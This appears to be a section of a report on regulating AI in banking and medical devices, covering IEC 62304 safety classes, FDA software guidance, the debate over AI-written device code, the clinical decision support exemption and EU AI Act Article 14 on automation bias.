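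In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools they can use, even though federal guidance stops short of rules. The OCC's November framework partly fills this gap by giving examiners a common set of considerations for generative and agentic AI. But banks are free to ignore it, and only one of the three federal agencies requires its examiners to start from it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had said in May that supervisors should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

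A flexible approach depends on supervisors learning which controls work, but they have little public evidence about how often bank staff miss AI errors. When the agencies replaced SR 11-7, they said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. They could learn whether banks' review procedures catch mistakes by asking for results from tests with planted errors, repeat investigations of closed alerts, and comparisons of agent-written and human-written code. Descriptions of the procedures would add little to what examiners already collect.

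## What do medical device regulators require?

Medical device regulators require manufacturers to show that their software is safe for its intended use, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. The main international standard, IEC 62304, requires more documents and checks when a software failure could do more harm, and it has no separate rules for AI-written code. The FDA and EU law both identify automation bias as a danger for people who act on AI output. The FDA considers it when deciding which software to exempt from device rules, and the EU will require makers of high-risk AI to help users stay aware of it.

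### Classes A, B and C

IEC 62304 sets out the work involved in developing and maintaining device software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. The standard is voluntary, but the FDA recognises the amended version and auditors routinely check for the documents it requires, according to *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), an article by the AI consulting firm IntuitionLabs.

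A manufacturer puts each software system in a class by asking what could happen if it failed. LDRA's *Ease the Heartache of Medical Device Software Certification*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, shows the steps:

1. Could a failure expose someone to a hazard? If not, the software is in Class A.
2. If it could, is the risk still unacceptable after counting safeguards outside the software? If not, the software is in Class A.
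3. If the risk is unacceptable, could the failure kill or seriously injure someone? If so, the software is in Class C. Otherwise, it is in Class B.

Software belongs in Class C until the manufacturer shows that a lower class is justified. The manufacturer must also assume that the software will fail, so it cannot rely on an estimate like AECL's one in 100 billion for the Therac-25. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, notes that manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption applies only to choosing the class.

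According to MatrixReq (2016), safeguards outside the software can be hardware or software running on a separate processor. The hypothetical infusion pump's limit of 50 mL/h would not count, because it is part of the same software as the dose calculation, but a separate device that physically restricted the flow might. The Therac-25's software would have been in Class C, because AECL had removed many of the hardware interlocks that could have justified a lower class.

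The next table shows the main differences between the classes since the 2015 amendment. A unit is the smallest part into which the manufacturer divides the software.

| Work required | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software requirements and test the software against them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat tests after a change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describe the main parts and how they connect | No | Yes | Yes |
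| Verify each unit, and test units as they come together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document a detailed design for each unit | No | No | Yes |
| Check units for event order, data flow and boundary values, where relevant | No | No | Yes |

The last row is relevant to two faults described earlier. A check on the order of events might have exposed the Therac-25's failure to notice a quick edit. A check on data flow would trace the patient's weight through the pump's code and show that the converted figure never reaches the dose calculation. The standard cannot ensure that anyone does these checks carefully, and a coding agent could write the record of a check as easily as the code.

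A manufacturer can put part of a system in a lower class if it shows that a fault there cannot affect the more dangerous parts. This saves work, but the manufacturer has to judge correctly how the parts interact. If it treated the pump's weight-entry screen as harmless, the screen would get fewer checks than the dose calculation that depends on it.

Meeting IEC 62304's requirements for a lower safety class may not satisfy the FDA. The standard omits some elements of software validation for lower classes. SoftwareCPR, a consultancy, points out that the FDA's 2002 guidance essentially calls for every element whatever the risk, though the rigour can vary.

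IEC 62304 also does not cover validation and final release of the device, even when the device is entirely software. A pump could therefore meet the standard and still accept an adult infusion rate on a children's ward.

### How risk analysis determines the checks

The class depends on a risk analysis, for which IEC 62304 relies on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. The manufacturer lists the hazards and the sequences of events that could expose someone to each one. It then estimates the risk from the probability and severity of the harm, reduces any unacceptable risk, and checks that the safeguards work.

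AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the US edition of IEC 62304, requires manufacturers to consider harm that software causes indirectly, such as by giving misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment. Software that only advises a doctor can therefore be in Class C. To judge the risk, the manufacturer has to consider how likely the doctor is to believe wrong advice, so automation bias belongs in the risk file.

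An omission from the risk file can also put software in the wrong class. Suppose AI drafts the analysis for an app that shows nurses each patient's weight from hospital records. The draft says the app only displays data and does not mention that nurses copy the weight into infusion pumps. If a reviewer misses this omission and accepts the draft, the app goes into Class A, and the manufacturer no longer has to verify the software unit that converts pounds to kilograms, which might have caught a conversion error.

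Changes after release get the same attention as the original development. AAMI's edition explains that many incidents involve servicing or maintenance, including inappropriate updates. The FDA likewise found that most software recalls in the 1990s came from changes made after the first release.

### Software of unknown provenance

Device software often contains components that the manufacturer did not develop under the required process. IEC 62304 calls two kinds of component SOUP (software of unknown provenance). The first is generally available software not developed specifically for a medical device, such as an open-source library. The second is existing software without adequate records of its development.

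In Classes B and C, the manufacturer must specify what it needs each SOUP component to do and what hardware and software the component needs to run. It must also examine the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could contribute to a hazard. These duties apply to a library that a coding agent adds to make a task easier. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary might not notice the library, but an automatic inventory of components could detect it.

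Code that an agent writes for a new pump does not fit the first part of the SOUP definition, because it was written for that device. An old AI-written prototype with no development records would fit the second part better. But IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) added a note that a complete medical device software system cannot be SOUP, so a manufacturer cannot have an agent write the whole product and then treat it as SOUP.

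### The second edition

The IEC is revising the standard and forecasts publication in October 2028. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was preparing a second. The institute does not expect a final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029.

The draft would replace the three classes with two levels. Level I essentially replaces Class A, and Level II replaces Classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The Johner Institute reports a discussion about letting manufacturers keep some distinction between Class B and Class C software in a planning document while still complying with the new edition.

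The draft also has an annex on health software that contains AI. According to IntuitionLabs, the annex offers guidance but adds no requirements. IntuitionLabs' detailed account of the draft mentions no rules for code written by AI.

One idea in the working group's plans is to rank methods of design review from pair programming, in which two developers work on the same code together, up to formal review. If a manufacturer counted a developer and a coding agent as a pair, the agent would be helping to review its own work.

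### Device software, coding tools and quality systems

The rules for an AI tool depend on what the manufacturer uses it for. Software inside the device, tools for building that software, and software that runs the factory or the quality system come under different requirements. The FDA's Computer Software Assurance guidance covers only factory and quality-system software. One AI agent could do work in all the areas below.

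| What the agent does | Does the assurance guidance cover this use? | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the pump's dose calculation | No | IEC 62304 and the FDA's 2002 guidance, for the resulting code |
| Suggests doses to nurses as part of the pump | No | The same rules, because the agent is now device software |
| Tests the program that runs the pump assembly line | Yes | The assurance guidance |
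| Sorts complaints about the pump | Yes | The assurance guidance |

For uses that the guidance covers, the manufacturer first identifies what the software is for, then considers how a failure could affect the safety or quality of the device. The effort spent checking the software should be no more than the risk requires. An agent that books meeting rooms would need very little testing, but one that sorts complaints would need careful testing if it could classify overdose reports as user error, because the manufacturer might then miss a pattern of injuries.

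The FDA lets manufacturers use unscripted tests, continuous monitoring and validation work done by suppliers. Relying on a supplier's validation saves effort, but it can become a form of automation bias if nobody checks whether the supplier tested the tool for the same task. The software must remain fit for its use throughout its life, so a manufacturer would need to consider what to retest when a supplier replaces the model behind an AI tool.

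The guidance is not binding, but US regulations require manufacturers to validate this software. The requirement is in ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems, which the regulations have incorporated since 2 February 2026.

Neither the assurance guidance nor IEC 62304 has a specific procedure for approving an AI coding tool that writes device software, but IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to control the tools and settings that could affect Class B and C software. Developers usually apply this to items such as the version of a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be recording the model version, standing instructions and available tools.

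This record would be less useful than the one for a compiler. The same compiler with the same settings normally turns the same source code into the same program, while an agent may write different code each time. Approving the agent once therefore provides little assurance about its next change, so the manufacturer still has to verify the code. The same applies to documents. The FDA told the drug maker Purolea to review what its AI agents produced.

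### The dispute over AI-written device code

According to Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), some consultants think AI-written code can never meet these requirements because it is too opaque, too likely to contain unverified components, and too hard to trace back to written requirements. The article doesn't name these consultants, and Innolitics has a reason to present them as too cautious because it sells help with FDA clearance, including a guaranteed clearance service.

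Innolitics replies that code written by people does not automatically comply either, because compliance depends on the evidence about the code and its origins. Its example is a hypothetical team of cardiologists who use AI to write a program that detects early heart failure. Innolitics would keep the program's core and surround it with a "wrapper" of other software that rejects bad input, handles crashes and checks that each result is within expected limits. The company would also write requirements, analyse the risks, replace unsafe components and test the whole system.

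The text of IEC 62304 does not support the claim that AI-written code is incompatible with the standard. The AAMI edition lets manufacturers choose their own development model, form of documentation and division of work, provided that they complete and document the required tasks. These provisions do not require a person to write the code. *Software as a Medical Device*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, likewise explains that the standard defines processes without prescribing development techniques.

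Innolitics is therefore right about authorship, but its wrapper would not be enough for the most dangerous software, Class C. The company starts by treating the AI-written program as a "black box", looking only at its inputs and outputs. For Class C software, the manufacturer must document a detailed design for each unit and verify that the code follows it, which requires someone to examine the code itself.

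When a nurse enters a weight in pounds into the infusion pump, the weight and the flow rate can both look normal, so a wrapper that checked only their limits would let the wrong dose through. The manufacturer could use the wrapper to justify a lower class only if the wrapper was outside the pump's software system and reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Writing the requirements after the code also risks shared-cause failure. If the cardiologists describe what the program should do by watching what it does, the requirements may repeat its mistakes. They would do better to write down the results they expect for a range of patients before running it. Innolitics itself gives similar advice for new projects, telling developers to treat the specification as the source of truth.

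Innolitics's evidence that the FDA will accept AI-written code is indirect. The company counts 2,589 FDA clearances of stand-alone medical software from 2016 to April 2026, including 963 for devices that use AI. But a device can use AI without AI having written its code. Innolitics also points out that the FDA has cleared software without a screen interface and software developed in short cycles. These clearances show that the agency can accept new ways of developing and delivering software, but not how it would judge a device whose developers had never read the code.

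According to Innolitics, the FDA sees the documents about a device's software but never the code, and those documents must describe the code accurately. AI weakens this arrangement because it can quickly produce requirements, test records and a risk file that agree with each other but share the same mistake. Companies could produce misleading documents before AI, too. The Johner Institute says even some large corporations keep two versions of their software requirements, one for auditors and one for developers.

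Other firms insist on human review. StarFish Medical, which designs devices, says a trained developer should always review AI output. This is stricter than IEC 62304, which lets manufacturers choose how to verify each unit. A manufacturer could in principle use tests and a machine-checked proof, without anyone reading every line. But Innolitics also requires someone to review and approve each change an agent makes, so the two firms disagree less than they appear to.

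Pradeep (2026), who works for the software vendor BotGauge AI, describes a hypothetical case in which a team releases an AI-written module for a diagnostic tool after it passes validation. Eighteen months later, an unusual combination of patient data makes the module misclassify results, and nobody on the team can fully explain why. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to investigate reported problems, which will be slow if the developers first have to work out how their own product works. A detailed design would help them if someone had checked it against the code before release.

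### Decision software that US law exempts

Some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device under US law. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets it. To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
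2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The next table applies the criteria to hypothetical products. The FDA would look at the details of each product, so the results are only likely outcomes.

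| Software | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy | Device | It analyses images |
| Suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes and shows the guidelines it used | Exempt | The doctor can review the basis |
| Suggests diagnoses from the same notes without giving reasons | Device | The doctor has nothing to review |
| Warns that a patient needs treatment for sepsis within minutes | Device | The doctor has too little time to review the basis |
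| Tells patients how much insulin to take | Device | The user is not a health professional |

The fourth criterion addresses automation bias, which the FDA describes as over-reliance on an automated system's suggestions. Urgency weighs against exemption because an explanation doesn't help someone who has no time to read it. For example, if a doctor needs five minutes to compare a sepsis warning with the patient's test results but must decide within two, the doctor has to accept or reject the warning without finishing that check, even if the software displays all its reasons.

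Even a sceptical doctor cannot complete a five-minute review in two minutes, so this argument does not depend on whether time pressure makes people more trusting. The evidence from clinical studies on that question is mixed.

The fourth criterion is weak because it concerns the clinician's opportunity to review, which protects patients only if the clinician uses it. In the study of dermatology physicians, those who thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. An exempt product could provide such citations, and because it would not need FDA clearance, the clinician's review would be one of the few remaining safeguards.

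The FDA's January guidance relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore do not have to add poor alternatives just to make a list. But this approach depends on the developer being right that only one option is suitable, and a clinician who sees no alternatives may be less likely to think of one.

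### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. High-risk uses include scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, but not detecting financial fraud. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale and the AI is either the device itself or one of its safety components.

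Most of the duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the user's organisation to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

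- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 places a separate duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital or bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

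These duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| High-risk use | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
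| AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Parliament's summary of the amendments, the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are ready. Providers may need them because Article 14 does not specify how to keep a radiologist or loan officer aware of automation bias.

Device makers will probably have to comply with the AI Act as well as EU device law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, written before the deal's final adoption, says the Digital Omnibus amendments exempt machinery from the Act's direct requirements but give medical devices no comparable exemption. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendments allow later legislation to limit duties that overlap with sector-specific rules. The exact duties for medical devices could therefore still change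 before August 2028.

Article 14 will not cover every use of AI in these products. If a coding agent writes the software for an infusion pump that contains no AI, the pump is not a high-risk AI system. A developer's automation bias may still put the nurse using the pump at risk, but only device law addresses that risk.

### Does awareness reduce the bias?

Awareness may reduce some errors, but there is little evidence that it is enough. In Skitka's experiment, forewarning reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

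People who read a warning about automation bias learn that some of the output may be wrong, but not which part. To catch the tumours the software misses, radiologists would have to search every apparently clear scan as carefully as they would without the software, which would use up much of the time it was supposed to save.

Article 14 allows better measures than a warning. Providers have to enable people to understand a system's limitations, so they could show how often it is right on a particular kind of case. Accuracy ratings beside each recommendation improved physicians' scores in one trial. Providers could also have clinicians give their own assessment before the software shows its recommendation, although this helps only some of the time.

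Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the person overseeing a system must catch. A provider could therefore add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual, and a hospital could have every radiologist sign a form confirming they had read it. To test whether the paragraph works, the provider could plant errors, including missed tumours, and compare radiologists who had read it with those who had not on how many they catch.
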